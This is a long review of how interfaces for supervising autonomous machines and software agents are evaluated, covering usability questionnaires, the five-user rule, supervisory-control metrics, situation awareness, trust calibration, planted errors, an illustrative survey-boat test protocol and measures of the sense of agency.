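Most of the programmers who overlooked a silent defect finished their task, passed the automatic tests and felt confident about the result. This could easily count as a success in a standard usability test. Researchers developed much of standard usability testing on office software, which does nothing until someone presses a key.

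### How a standard test works

In a usability test, people who resemble the intended users work through set tasks while a tester watches. The tester often asks them to think aloud, saying what they are looking for and what they expect to happen. *Systematic Literature Review of Automation and Artificial Intelligence in Usability Issue Detection* (Kuric, Demcak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes formative testing, done during design to find problems to fix, from summative testing, which measures whether a system meets a standard.

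In *SUS*, Brooke describes typical usability test sessions at the computer company DEC in the 1980s. Groups of about six customers visited a laboratory with one-way mirrors and cameras. Each had 25 to 30 minutes for the briefing, the tasks and a discussion.

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), an international standard also known as ISO 9241-11, defines usability as how well specified users can achieve specified goals in a specified context. It has three components:

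| Component | Definition | For the woman with the robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | How accurately and completely users achieve their goals | Does she get the tea, unspilled? |
| Efficiency | The resources used in relation to the results | How much time and effort does it take? |
| Satisfaction | How far the user's responses meet her needs and expectations | Is she comfortable using the arm? |

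ISO confirmed the standard in 2023. It defines these terms but doesn't prescribe a test method.

### Two common questionnaires

Brooke created the System Usability Scale (SUS) to measure satisfaction quickly at the end of DEC's sessions. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Half are positive, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and half are negative. A positive statement contributes the rating minus 1, and a negative one contributes 5 minus the rating. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100.

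A user who gives every positive statement a 4 and every negative one a 2 earns 3 points on each of the ten statements, for a score of 30 × 2.5 = 75. Someone who answers 3 throughout scores 50, well below the average of 68.

The scale is useful for comparing two versions of a product, but it doesn't show what is wrong with either, and its scores correlate only modestly with how well people do their tasks. Brooke had earlier studied displays for diagnosing faults in industrial plants, where users' opinions were not a major factor because safety depended on reaching the right conclusion. In *Building Better Interfaces for Remote Autonomous Systems*, Oury and Ritter similarly consider user experience a less suitable goal for control rooms than for consumer products.

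The other questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), measures workload. Operators rate six aspects of a task from 0 to 100. They also go through all 15 possible pairs of aspects and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an aspect is its weight. An operator who has spent an hour watching an unmanned boat might answer as follows:

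| Aspect | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Effort | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Mental demand | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance (0 is perfect) | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Time pressure | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score is 720 / 15 = 48. Researchers often skip the weights, according to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025). The unweighted average here would be 32.5. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, found 29 studies that compared the weighted and unweighted versions, and neither was consistently better.

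NASA-TLX suits supervisory control better than SUS does. Hart designed it for aviation, and the experiments behind it, described in Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, included supervisory control tasks. Boredom can make an apparently easy monitoring job very tiring, and NASA-TLX can show this. But Hart knew of no generally valid score above which workload is too high, and workload ratings don't always track performance. An operator who reports a low workload may be in full control of the boat or may have stopped watching it.

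### Whose action, and whose error?

When someone fills in a form, almost every change on the screen follows something they did, so a tester can trace a problem to a particular button or label. An agent asked to clean up old branches takes many steps after a single request, so a record of only the user's actions will show a typed request followed by a long wait.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) identifies eight assumptions of established testing that agentic AI systems strain. One is that a person can keep the system under control. This requires an accurate understanding of the system and the awareness, authority and time to intervene, none of which can be measured by counting the user's clicks.

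Errors also become harder to define. ISO defines a use error as something the user does or fails to do that leads to a result the manufacturer didn't intend or the user didn't expect. The definition excludes malfunctions of the system. Suppose the woman pushes left for her tea and the arm fetches the coffee because the software has misjudged her goal. Her command was correct, so giving it was not a use error. The arm may not have malfunctioned either, since an estimate based on probabilities will sometimes be wrong. But if she could have stopped the arm and didn't, her inaction might count as a use error.

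One tester could therefore record a use error, another a malfunction and a third nothing. ISO prefers "use error" to "user error" to avoid implying that the user is to blame, but the term still directs attention to what the user did or failed to do. The tester also needs to record the machine's error that gave the user something to correct.

### The same request with different results

Testers usually assume that every participant uses the same system, so that differences in results come from the people or the design. Language-model agents break this assumption. *AgentAssay* (2026) notes that an agent given the same input can choose different tools and give different answers, so one success may be luck. Differences between runs aren't always errors, however, because, as *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) points out, an agent can reach the same goal by several routes through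 an interface.

This variation can easily mislead a small test. Suppose two interfaces are equally good, and the agent behind both succeeds in 80 percent of runs, whatever the user does. If five people try each interface once, the totals will differ by at least two successes in about 22 percent of comparisons. A tester might see five successes with one design and three with the other, and wrongly conclude that the first is better.

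Machines without a language model can also respond differently to the same command. In one aircraft, turning a wheel changed the rate of climb, but turning the same wheel a moment later cancelled the aircraft's levelling off. A boat given the same command can follow a different course depending on wind and kelp. Testers can script the machine's behavior to give every participant the same experience, but then they can't learn how often each behavior normally occurs.

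### Finished tasks that went wrong

A user who produces the required letter with a word processor has shown that she can operate the program. But an agent can complete a task for someone who doesn't understand its interface at all, or produce a wrong result that looks finished.

ISO's definition of effectiveness includes accuracy, so a careful tester would check the result and mark a wrong answer as a failure. The other two components, efficiency and satisfaction, could still favor the user who missed the problem. In the experiment with silent defects, people finished sooner when they missed the defect, so they would score better on efficiency. The SUS, which measures satisfaction, includes the statement "I felt very confident using the system", as the *System Usability Scale (SUS) Score Calculator* shows. Raising that answer from 3 to 5 adds five points to the score, whether or not the confidence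 is justified.

Standard usability testing can also miss side effects, because ISO treats avoiding harm as a separate outcome from usability. A robot arm could bring the tea quickly, satisfy its user and knock her neighbour's glasses off the table without lowering its score on any of the three components, unless the tester had made leaving the glasses undisturbed part of the goal.

### What a first session leaves out

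DEC's sessions lasted no longer than half an hour. Bainbridge thought people could monitor an uneventful display effectively for only about that long, so a test of that length would end just as their attention began to lapse. Anthropic's testers were also less likely to refuse a dangerous command later in a session, so a test with only ten requests would have overestimated their vigilance.

Both the machine and the user's trust in it can change over longer periods. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) warns that an agent's behavior can drift as its memory, software and surroundings change. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as changing with the user's experience and the system's reputation.

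A first session can also make a machine look worse than it is. Beginners who add waypoints by accident may soon learn not to, and people can learn to work around a robot's unhelpful assistance. A first session therefore doesn't show whether performance will improve or worsen with practice.

Repeating the questionnaire later may not solve this. Brooke cites research by Jeff Sauro in which people gave similar SUS scores after seeing a system for five or six seconds and after using it for an extended period. This is convenient for testing a website, but it suggests that the score depends heavily on first impressions and might not change even if the user's vigilance declined.

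### Thinking aloud while watching

When users think aloud, testers can more easily see why they are stuck. Nielsen and Landauer suggest that a test based only on logs might need more users than one in which people think aloud. Testers usually assume that talking doesn't change how users do the task.

That is less plausible for someone supervising a machine. She has little to do except watch, and describing what she sees gives her a reason to keep watching. She might then notice a boat leaving its line that she would have missed in silence, so the test would overestimate how well operators monitor the boat at work. Talking could also slow her down when she has to take over quickly.

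On the other hand, a participant who is thinking aloud might describe the display without taking it in, as Bainbridge warned operators can do when they keep a log. Testers could check this by having half the participants work in silence and comparing how many errors each group notices.

### Five users and a rare mismatch

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, analysed tests and expert reviews of 11 interfaces, including a word processor and telephone banking. If each user has a probability p of revealing a problem, and users are independent of one another, the expected share of problems that n users reveal is

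1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The average p was 0.31, so a test with five users would find about 84 percent of the problems (1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84). *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000) puts the figure at 85 percent and recommends three tests with five users each, with a redesign after each test, instead of a single test with 15.

The result depends heavily on p:

| Chance that one user reveals the problem | 5 users | 15 users | 100 users |
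|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (highest in the 11 studies) | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 31% (average) | 84% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 12% (lowest) | 47% | 85% | over 99% |
| 2% (a rare mismatch) | 10% | 26% | 87% |

If a mismatch affects 2 percent of users, there is only a 10 percent chance that at least one of five test users will encounter it. Raising that chance to 84 percent would take about 90 users.

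In the studies, the chance that a single user would reveal a given problem (p) was lowest for an office suite that combined several programs. Fifteen users found 145 problems in it, and 76 of those appeared with only one user. An agent that can operate every program on a computer is probably more like this suite than a telephone banking menu.

Nielsen and Landauer point out that a test finds a problem only if the user experiences it and the tester notices. If a mismatch arises for 2 percent of users and the tester recognises it half the time, the chance of finding it with any one user (p) is 0.01, and a test with five users has about a 5 percent chance of revealing it.

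Repeating the task can help. If every run has an independent 2 percent risk of a mismatch, five people who each do 20 runs have a combined 87 percent chance of encountering one, the same as 100 people who each do one run. But if the mismatch arises only for the 2 percent of users who word a request in a certain way, the same five people could repeat the task any number of times without encountering it.

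The formula also counts a misleading icon and a deleted folder as one problem each. Nielsen and Landauer cite evidence that user tests are much more likely to find severe problems than minor ones. That is reassuring when severe problems stop most users, but an agent's worst mistake may be very rare. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* reports that the formula holds for simple problem counts but could be highly misleading about frequency and severity.

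### What carries over

The five-user rule remains useful for the fixed parts of an interface. If a label is illegible or beginners keep adding waypoints by accident, a test with a handful of people will probably reveal it. Ordinary tests can also show how quickly someone learns the controls, and whether she can find the stop button, reset the machine and tell which mode it is in. They can't show whether she would realise unprompted that she needs to stop it.

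Such problems still matter for software agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a study in which novices used commercial agents for the kinds of task that the agents' makers advertise. Usability barriers limited how well the novices could delegate work and oversee it.

One could argue that standard testing is sufficient if testers choose the tasks well. ISO's definition of usability covers any specified goal and context, so a tester could have someone supervise a robot arm for two hours, make the arm reach for the wrong cup, and define success as stopping it in time. Failing to act already counts as a use error, and NASA-TLX works for monitoring tasks.

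The argument is right about the definitions. Short sessions, five participants and counting completed tasks are habits that testers can change. But testers can choose the tasks well only if they know which mistakes the machine will make, and no list of its possible departures from instructions is complete. They also need a way to make a rare mistake happen during the session, which is why some researchers plant mistakes.

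### What medical regulators require

Rules for medical devices already require manufacturers to choose test tasks by how dangerous they are. The international standard IEC 62366-1, *Medical devices*, requires them to identify possible use errors and hazards, describe the situations in which these could cause harm, and select some of those situations for a summative test. They run formative tests first, while they can still change the design.

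The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach. Fiala and Maiorana (2026) explain in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* that a task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, would or could cause serious harm. Stopping a machine can therefore be a critical task, provided the manufacturer has listed it as a task. The FDA revised its main usability guidance in August 2026, but the consultancy Research Collective reports that the central framework is intact.

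Since 1 August 2026, the FDA has also applied new guidance on how much of this evidence manufacturers should submit:

| Example | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|
| Software that detects lesions gets a new algorithm but keeps its interface | A conclusion and short summary |
| An implanted drug pump gets a larger reservoir, with no effect on critical tasks | Reasons why no new user test is necessary |
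| The device that programs the pump gets a touch screen | A full report with a new user test |

The manufacturer of the lesion detector still has to manage its risks, and the FDA's sample statement refers to an analysis that found no additional safeguards were necessary. But a new algorithm can change which lesions the software misses even if every button stays the same. If it misses fewer, doctors may become less careful with images it leaves unmarked. The earlier user test can't show whether doctors would still catch the lesions that the new algorithm misses.

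## How are interfaces for supervising autonomy evaluated instead?

To find out whether doctors would catch the lesions a program misses, a tester has to record both the program's errors and the doctors' responses. Researchers who study supervisory control have long measured both. Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, sort the measures into five classes. Here they are for an operator supervising an unmanned boat as it surveys a channel in parallel lines:

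| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mission effectiveness | Whether operator and machine achieve the goal | Share of the channel with usable data |
| Machine behavior | How well the machine works by itself | How long the boat stays within 1 metre of its line without help |
| Human behavior | What the operator attends to, notices, decides and does | How soon she notices the boat drifting |
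| Precursors of human behavior | The mental and physical state behind it | Workload, fatigue, knowledge of where the boat is |
| Collaboration | How well operator and machine understand each other | Whether she trusts the boat more when it is more reliable |

Pina and colleagues recommend using at least one measure from each class. When they reviewed their own laboratory's experiments, they found that they had consistently measured mission results and reaction times but neglected attention and collaboration, and that many of their measures duplicated one another.

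A mission can succeed despite poor supervision. If the boat never leaves its line, the survey succeeds whether or not anyone is watching. The mission's result is still useful as a check on the other measures. If operators seem overloaded and unaware but the mission goes well, either the system is very robust or, more likely, one of the measures is wrong.

### How many machines can one person run?

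Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. If a boat can run alone for 60 seconds and needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator has time to attend to four other boats before returning to it:

machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60/15 + 1 = 5

This number, known as fan-out, is an upper limit. If the operator takes 5 seconds to decide which boat to attend to next, a round of five boats takes 100 seconds instead of 75, and each boat waits 25 seconds too long.

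The formula is more misleading if boats go wrong without the operator noticing. Suppose a boat leaves its line at a random moment during the 60 seconds when the operator is busy with the others. She returns after 30 seconds on average, by which time a boat travelling at 12 knots has gone about 185 metres. If she recognises the problem on only half of her visits, it lasts another 75-second round on average, and the boat goes about 650 metres in total.

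She could catch problems sooner by looking at each boat twice while it runs alone, for 5 seconds each time. Each boat would then take up 25 seconds of every 75, so she could run three boats instead of five.

Testers can also overestimate the neglect time if they take it from the log of a boat with a false position estimate.

Pina and colleagues describe a direct measure of unnoticed problems, which is how long a machine performs badly because the operator is unaware of the problem. This is difficult to measure because an operator who has not responded may have noticed the problem but be busy with another machine.

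The number of machines one person can handle also depends on the operator's task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016) used separate studies to examine how many unmanned aircraft one person can monitor and how many one person can control. When the project began, operators had to compare each aircraft's health data with a manufacturer's checklist while flying the mission. The researchers tested an interface with orange and red fault indicators. Such indicators can speed up each check, but only for faults the software recognises.

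### What the operator knows

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what is happening. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and predicting what they will do next.

In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the tester stops a simulation at random moments, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions. The boat's operator might have to say how far the boat is from the bank, which mode it is in and where it will be in a minute. The tester then compares her answers with the simulator's record.

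This gives an objective score, but it also tests memory. An operator may have understood the situation but forgotten a detail once the screen went blank. Freezing also disrupts the task, so Pina and colleagues recommend the method for studies that do not measure performance at the same time.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the tester leaves the displays on, asks the operator questions and measures how quickly she answers. She answers fastest if she already knows, more slowly if she has to look, and slowest if she doesn't know where to look. But a busy operator also answers slowly, so the method partly measures workload. The questions can also give hints, since an operator who is asked whether the boat is on its line will probably check.

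Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier but less informative, because people can't report what they don't know they have missed. In one experiment that Pina and colleagues cite, about half the participants based their rating on how much information they had attended to, and the other half on how much they thought they had overlooked.

### Trust that matches the machine

Trust is well calibrated if it matches the machine's reliability. An operator who trusts a machine too much may not step in when it goes wrong, while one who trusts it too little may not use it when it would help.

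A single rating can't show whether trust is calibrated. Suppose a robot arm picks the right cup 90 percent of the time when its camera has a clear view, and 50 percent of the time when a milk jug blocks the view. If the two situations are equally common, the arm is right 70 percent of the time overall. An operator who expects 70 percent in every situation is correct on average, but she will watch the arm too closely when the view is clear and not closely enough when it is blocked. Testers should therefore measure trust separately in easy and difficult conditions.

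Evaluators can measure an operator's trust in a robotic arm by asking how often she expects it to be right or by observing how often she lets it continue. The observations are ambiguous, because an operator who lets a wrong action continue may trust the arm or may not have noticed the error.

### Noticing, acting and intervening needlessly

To override a machine, an operator has to notice the need, decide to step in and then act. Timing each step separately shows which one the designer needs to improve. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (2026) proposes measuring the time to acknowledge an alert separately from the time to verify a target. An operator who acknowledges every alert within a second may just be silencing the alarm.

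A fast override can also be a bad one. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. In each recording, the robot failed at one point, for example by getting stuck. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new waypoint. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with the moment when the robot had been stuck at the failure point for 10 seconds.

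Novices intervened earlier than more experienced people. To find out whether this helped, Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation from each intervention and compared the area the robot explored with the area it explored by itself:

value of an override = result with the override − result without it

Interventions by the intermediate and experienced groups were significantly better than leaving the robot alone, but the novices' were not (p = 0.13). In one tunnel, the robot did better by itself than with human help. It made its first serious mistake late in the mission, and only a few participants recognised and corrected it.

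Participants' confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their interventions. On average, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.2. The differences between groups are uncertain because only 19 people gave ratings and five participants were experienced.

The study can't show how often people intervene when nothing is wrong, because every tunnel contained a failure. Measuring that would also require runs in which the machine works correctly.

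### Two tools for judging a display

Testers can have people evaluate the display instead of measuring operators' performance. The Modified Cooper-Harper scale for unmanned-vehicle displays does this with a flowchart modelled on one that test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. After using the display, the operator answers up to three questions: whether she can complete the task safely, whether the display helps, and whether it helps her change the plan. Her answers lead to a group of problem descriptions, and she selects one. The ratings run from 1 (excellent) to 10 (essential information is missing or arrives too late).

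A rating of 9 covers controls that are confusing or easy to use incorrectly, including those that cause mode confusion. *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays* (Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a Predator B drone that crashed in Arizona in 2006. Its two consoles were nearly identical, but the same lever controlled airspeed on one and the camera on the other. The pilot forgot to match the controls before switching consoles.

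Donmez and colleagues tested the scale with 60 students, who supervised either one simulated aircraft or four ground robots for 15 minutes. Of the 57 who identified problems with the display, 49 (86 percent) said the scale had helped, and 18 (32 percent) said they couldn't have recognised the problems without it. No group looked for problems without the scale, so the evidence that it helped is the students' own opinion. The researchers acknowledge that the scale may be no better than existing methods, such as expert reviews.

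Comparing the ratings with the mistakes an experimenter recorded gives better evidence. Of the 16 students who repeatedly misused the display, 10 rated it in the range that means it needs improvement, compared with 10 of the 44 who made few or no mistakes. The scale therefore seems to reflect real difficulties in using the display.

Adapting the wording to the mission also seemed to help. Nine students who used a version written for the ground robots reported that it was hard to send a robot to the right place, a problem nobody reported with the general version. However, many students found the adapted wording too long.

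The other tool, M-GEDIS-UAV, is a checklist for displays that control unmanned aircraft. *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control* (Kaber, 2018) describes its nine worksheets, which contain about 300 criteria and take a novice about two and a half hours to complete. The result is the percentage of criteria that the display fails.

In *Enhancement and Application of a UAV Control Interface Evaluation Technique* (Zhang, Feltner and colleagues, 2020), three human factors experts and three novices applied the checklist to three displays. The experts' scores agreed closely, which the researchers took to mean that users of the tool need training in usability analysis. The checklist also gave a significantly lower score to a display overloaded with data. With only three experts, the study is weak evidence of how well other experts would agree.

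A display can also score a high percentage despite a serious fault. Kaber cites a threshold from earlier work under which a display that meets 80 percent of guidelines needs no further revision. With 300 criteria, a display could fail 60 and still pass, even if one of those 60 was showing the current mode. Kaber notes that there is little evidence about which guidelines matter most, and that some contradict one another.

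Zhang (2017), in *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested whether the scores predict what happens to operators. Forty-eight people each used one of three versions of a control display. Zhang found the scores useful for predicting workload, although with only three versions, any measure that ranked them correctly might have looked useful. Kaber reports results from what appears to be the same experiment:

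| | Enhanced | Ordinary | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings detected | 95% | 92% | 81% |
| Average time to detect a warning | 4.1 s | 9.8 s | 9.7 s |
| Correct answers about the aircraft and mission | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 37 | 44 | 49 |

The enhanced version automatically marked readings outside their normal range, which probably explains the faster detection. The experiment doesn't show whether operators would notice a problem that the software failed to mark. Some of the knowledge questions, such as how many "Delete" options a menu contained, were also poor tests of situation awareness.

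### Planting mistakes

Neither tool shows whether an operator would notice a mismatch. Errors are so rare in many jobs that some operators never encounter a critical one in their careers, as Pina and colleagues point out. Testers can solve this by planting errors, called seeded mismatches, at known times.

Inferring operators' awareness from their actions works only if the right response is clear in advance. In a flight simulator study that Pina and colleagues describe, pilots about to land overheard radio messages suggesting that another aircraft was still on the runway. The researchers treated a lack of action as a lack of awareness. But most pilots asked air traffic control for confirmation instead of immediately breaking off the landing, and asking was also a sign of awareness.

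Testers need to plant enough errors to draw statistical conclusions, but not so many that operators start looking for them. Unexpected events also change operators' workload, so Pina and colleagues advise against measuring normal workload in the same session.

Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023), in *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, planted errors in a robot arm that 13 people controlled remotely. The participants sorted three objects into boxes of matching colors. Under shared control, they moved the arm near an object or box and pressed a button to have the robot grasp or release the object. Under supervisory control, the robot did the whole task while they watched for errors and corrected them.

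The researchers first ran the task without planted errors:

| | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Share of time looking at the relevant areas | 71% | 63% | 48% |

Supervisory control was the fastest and easiest, and 12 of the 13 participants preferred it. But they watched the robot least when using it.

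The researchers then introduced one, two or three errors into each run of six actions. The robot either chose the wrong object or box, or missed when grasping or placing an object. With three wrong choices, runs took significantly longer and required more physical effort under both kinds of control. Wrong choices generally took more effort to correct than missed grasps.

The number of errors did not significantly affect mental workload, which Lin and colleagues estimated from pupil size and eye movements. Supervisory control required less mental effort than shared control when the robot was reliable, but about as much when it was unreliable. They suggest that participants had to watch an unreliable robot more carefully.

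If errors were occasional, 12 of the 13 still preferred supervisory control. If errors were frequent, five preferred it and five preferred manual control. People were also more willing to use an unreliable robot if its errors were easy to correct.

Only 12 of the 156 runs with planted errors failed, 5 under shared control and 7 under supervisory control. Participants did much better than the programmers who fixed 39 percent of silent defects, but the participants' task was easier. They could see on camera when the robot reached for the wrong object, and they soon had reason to expect errors because every run contained at least one. The study therefore shows how people cope with errors they expect, but not how well they would notice one after a long period without any.

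### Hidden operators, simulators and field observation

Testers can study how people respond to a machine before it is finished. In a Wizard-of-Oz test, a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is working by itself. A tester could make a robot arm reach for the wrong cup at a chosen moment, without writing software to infer goals, and see whether participants notice and how they try to stop it. The test can't show how often the finished arm would make that mistake, and the hidden person may understand a participant's intent better than software would.

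The hidden person also needs precise instructions. In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) let remote operators take over from an on-screen character that held conversations by itself. Participants in the main experiment knew about the operator, so this was not a true Wizard-of-Oz test. In pilot sessions, the operators were supposed to take over whenever a conversation broke down, but nearly half never did, even during long silences. The researchers then added prompts that indicated when to take over and why. In a Wizard-of-Oz test without a script, the machine could similarly behave differently from one participant to the next.

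Simulators let testers repeat dangerous events exactly and know the machine's true state at every moment. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe more realistic stages of testing, in which running the control software on the spacecraft's own processor reveals timing problems, and connecting real sensors and motors reveals faults that a simulation leaves out. At every stage, they want the software's actions to affect what happens next, which is impossible with recorded data. The same applies to tests of operators, because a recording of a drifting boat can show whether someone notices the drift but can't respond when they try to correct it.

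Field observation reveals conditions that a simulator's designer might leave out. The interviews and observations of unmanned-boat crews, for example, identified patchy kelp and riverbanks that shift with the seasons. But an observer can count the mismatches an operator misses only with an independent record of where the boat should have been and where it was. A rare mismatch could also take months to occur.

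### An example protocol for a survey boat

The following protocol is an illustration, not an established method, and its results are invented. It tests a display for supervising the construction survey, which allows errors of up to 1 metre.

Twenty-four trained operators each supervise one simulated boat for 80 minutes while it follows 40 lines, each taking two minutes. The tester tells them that the boat can make mistakes, as it can in real work, and that they will learn the study's full purpose afterwards.

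| Number of lines | What the boat does | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Follows the planned line | Leave it alone |
| 3 | Goes round a moored barge and returns to the line | Leave it alone |
| 1 | Drifts away from the line | Override |
| 1 | Follows a waypoint that the tester has misplaced | Override |
| 1 | Appears on its line on the map while the camera shows it too close to the bank | Override |

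The first mismatch comes after about 20 correct lines, or 40 minutes, so that attention has time to lapse as Bainbridge described. The others come around lines 32 and 38. The tester varies these positions slightly so that participants can't warn one another, and changes the order so that each type of mismatch comes first for eight participants. Two of the detours round a barge come before the first mismatch, so that participants have seen departures that need no response.

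For a robot arm, each line would become one fetch. A detour would take the arm around the milk jug, and a mismatch would send it to the wrong cup. If each fetch took 15 seconds, 40 minutes before the first mismatch would require 160 correct fetches, so the tester should plan that time as well as the number of trials.

The simulator records the operator's commands, the boat's true position and everything on the display, all timestamped by the same clock. Participants also press a button as soon as they suspect a problem, so the tester can time noticing separately from acting. The button doesn't affect the boat, but it may make people more watchful. The tester could check for this by leaving it out for some participants.

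Suppose the boat drifts sideways at 5 centimetres per second and reaches the 1-metre limit after 20 seconds:

| Operator | Presses button | Overrides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 s | 14 s | Acted in time |
| B | 8 s | 27 s | Noticed in time but acted too late |
| C | 31 s | 35 s | Noticed too late |
| D | Never | Never | Missed it |

Operator B may have had trouble with the controls, and operator C may have needed a clearer display. An average response time would leave out operator D, so the main result should be the share of operators who acted in time.

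Participants' response to the first mismatch is the best guide to how people normally supervise the machine, because they may be suspicious afterwards. If 12 of the 24 participants catch it, the detection rate is 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 31 to 69 percent. A test would need nearly 60 people per display to show reliably that another display raises the rate from 50 to 75 percent.

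For the whole session, the tester counts an override on any of the 37 lines without a mismatch as a false alarm. With 24 people per display, there are 72 mismatches and 888 other lines. Two displays might produce these results:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches overridden | 45 (63%) | 60 (83%) |
| Other lines overridden | 44 (5%) | 178 (20%) |
| Share of overrides that were necessary | 51% | 25% |
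| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Sensitivity measures how well operators distinguish mismatches from correct behavior:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that operators override equally often whether or not anything is wrong. Operators with display B catch more mismatches because they intervene more often, not because they are better at telling when something is wrong. Display B could still be the better choice if a missed error ruins a day's work and a needless override takes only a few seconds. The tester should also report overrides during the detours separately, since an override then could send the boat towards the barge.

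On another day, the same people supervise the boat without planted mismatches. The tester freezes the simulation at random times to ask about the boat's position, mode and next movement, and measures workload at the end. Asking these questions in the first session could tell participants what to watch for. After each session, participants estimate how often the boat is right in open water and near the bank, and the tester compares their estimates with the boat's record.

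After a session with planted mismatches, the tester debriefs the participant, first asking whether anything unusual happened, without mentioning any mismatch. The tester then replays each mismatch and asks what the participant saw and what they thought the boat was doing. Someone who never saw the boat drift needs a different display from someone who saw it and assumed the boat was avoiding something.

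Finally, the tester tells participants which errors were planted and asks whether they had suspected this. If many had, the measured detection rate is probably too high. The tester also explains that the planted errors don't indicate how often the real boat fails, so that participants don't return to work trusting it too much or too little.

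## Do operators prefer the assistance that performs best?

People sometimes prefer a slower machine that leaves them more control. In the study by Javdani and colleagues, for example, participants grasped objects faster with one kind of assistance but tended to prefer another. One possible reason is the sense of agency, the experience of causing what happens.

According to the comparator model, a leading theory of this experience, people predict the outcome of an action and compare it with what they perceive. If the two match, they feel they caused the outcome. If the woman with the robot arm pushes left and the arm swings right, the mismatch weakens that feeling. The model could also explain why some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants didn't notice that the robot had taken over.

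### Asking people or timing their perception

Psychologists distinguish the immediate feeling of agency from the judgement people make when they reflect on who caused something. Questionnaires measure the judgement. Collier and colleagues, for example, had people rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

Researchers usually measure the feeling of agency through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (2019) describes the original procedure. Participants watch a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. For comparison, they also do this when they press the key and no tone follows, and when they hear the tone without pressing the key.

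Suppose a tone follows a key press by 250 milliseconds. A participant judges both times correctly when the events occur separately, but when her key press causes the tone, she judges the press to be 15 milliseconds later than it was and the tone 45 milliseconds earlier. The interval therefore seems to last 190 milliseconds, and the 60-millisecond difference is the binding effect. In a quicker version, people estimate the interval directly. Both versions need a distinct action and a distinct effect, which are hard to find when someone is steering a robot arm continuously.

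*Measuring the Sense of Agency* (2020) reports that researchers often find inconsistent correlations between the two kinds of measure, or none at all. The two diverged in an experiment by Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), described in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. Participants pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. The arrow keys let participants choose the direction, while the space bar made the computer choose at random.

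Whichever key they used, the 47 people in the analysis underestimated the time between their key press and the voice, but not the time between the voice and the movement. By this measure, they felt agency over the computer's spoken response but not over the movement that followed. Yet when asked, they generally judged that they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction.

Someone who gives a software agent a specific request may similarly accept responsibility for the result on reflection, without having felt it at the time. Didion and colleagues therefore recommend designs that prompt users to reflect. But their evidence about the final result is indirect, because the second interval began with the computer's voice, not the participant's own action.

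### Five levels of help from a robot arm

Collier and colleagues had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. The machine's share of control was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants weren't told which. They did five pairs of grasps. After each pair, they said which grasp had involved more assistance, or that the two were equal, and used four statements to rate their sense of agency during the second grasp.

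Ratings on all four statements fell as the machine's share rose. Most of the change came in the middle of the range, with no significant difference between shares of 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1. The software always aimed for the right can, so wrong guesses can't explain the decline. An arm can apparently weaken the user's sense of agency just by taking a different route to the object she wants.

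When the shares in a pair differed by 0.1, most participants thought the two shares were equal. When the difference was 0.2 or more, most answered correctly. This threshold is rough because each person judged each size of difference only once.

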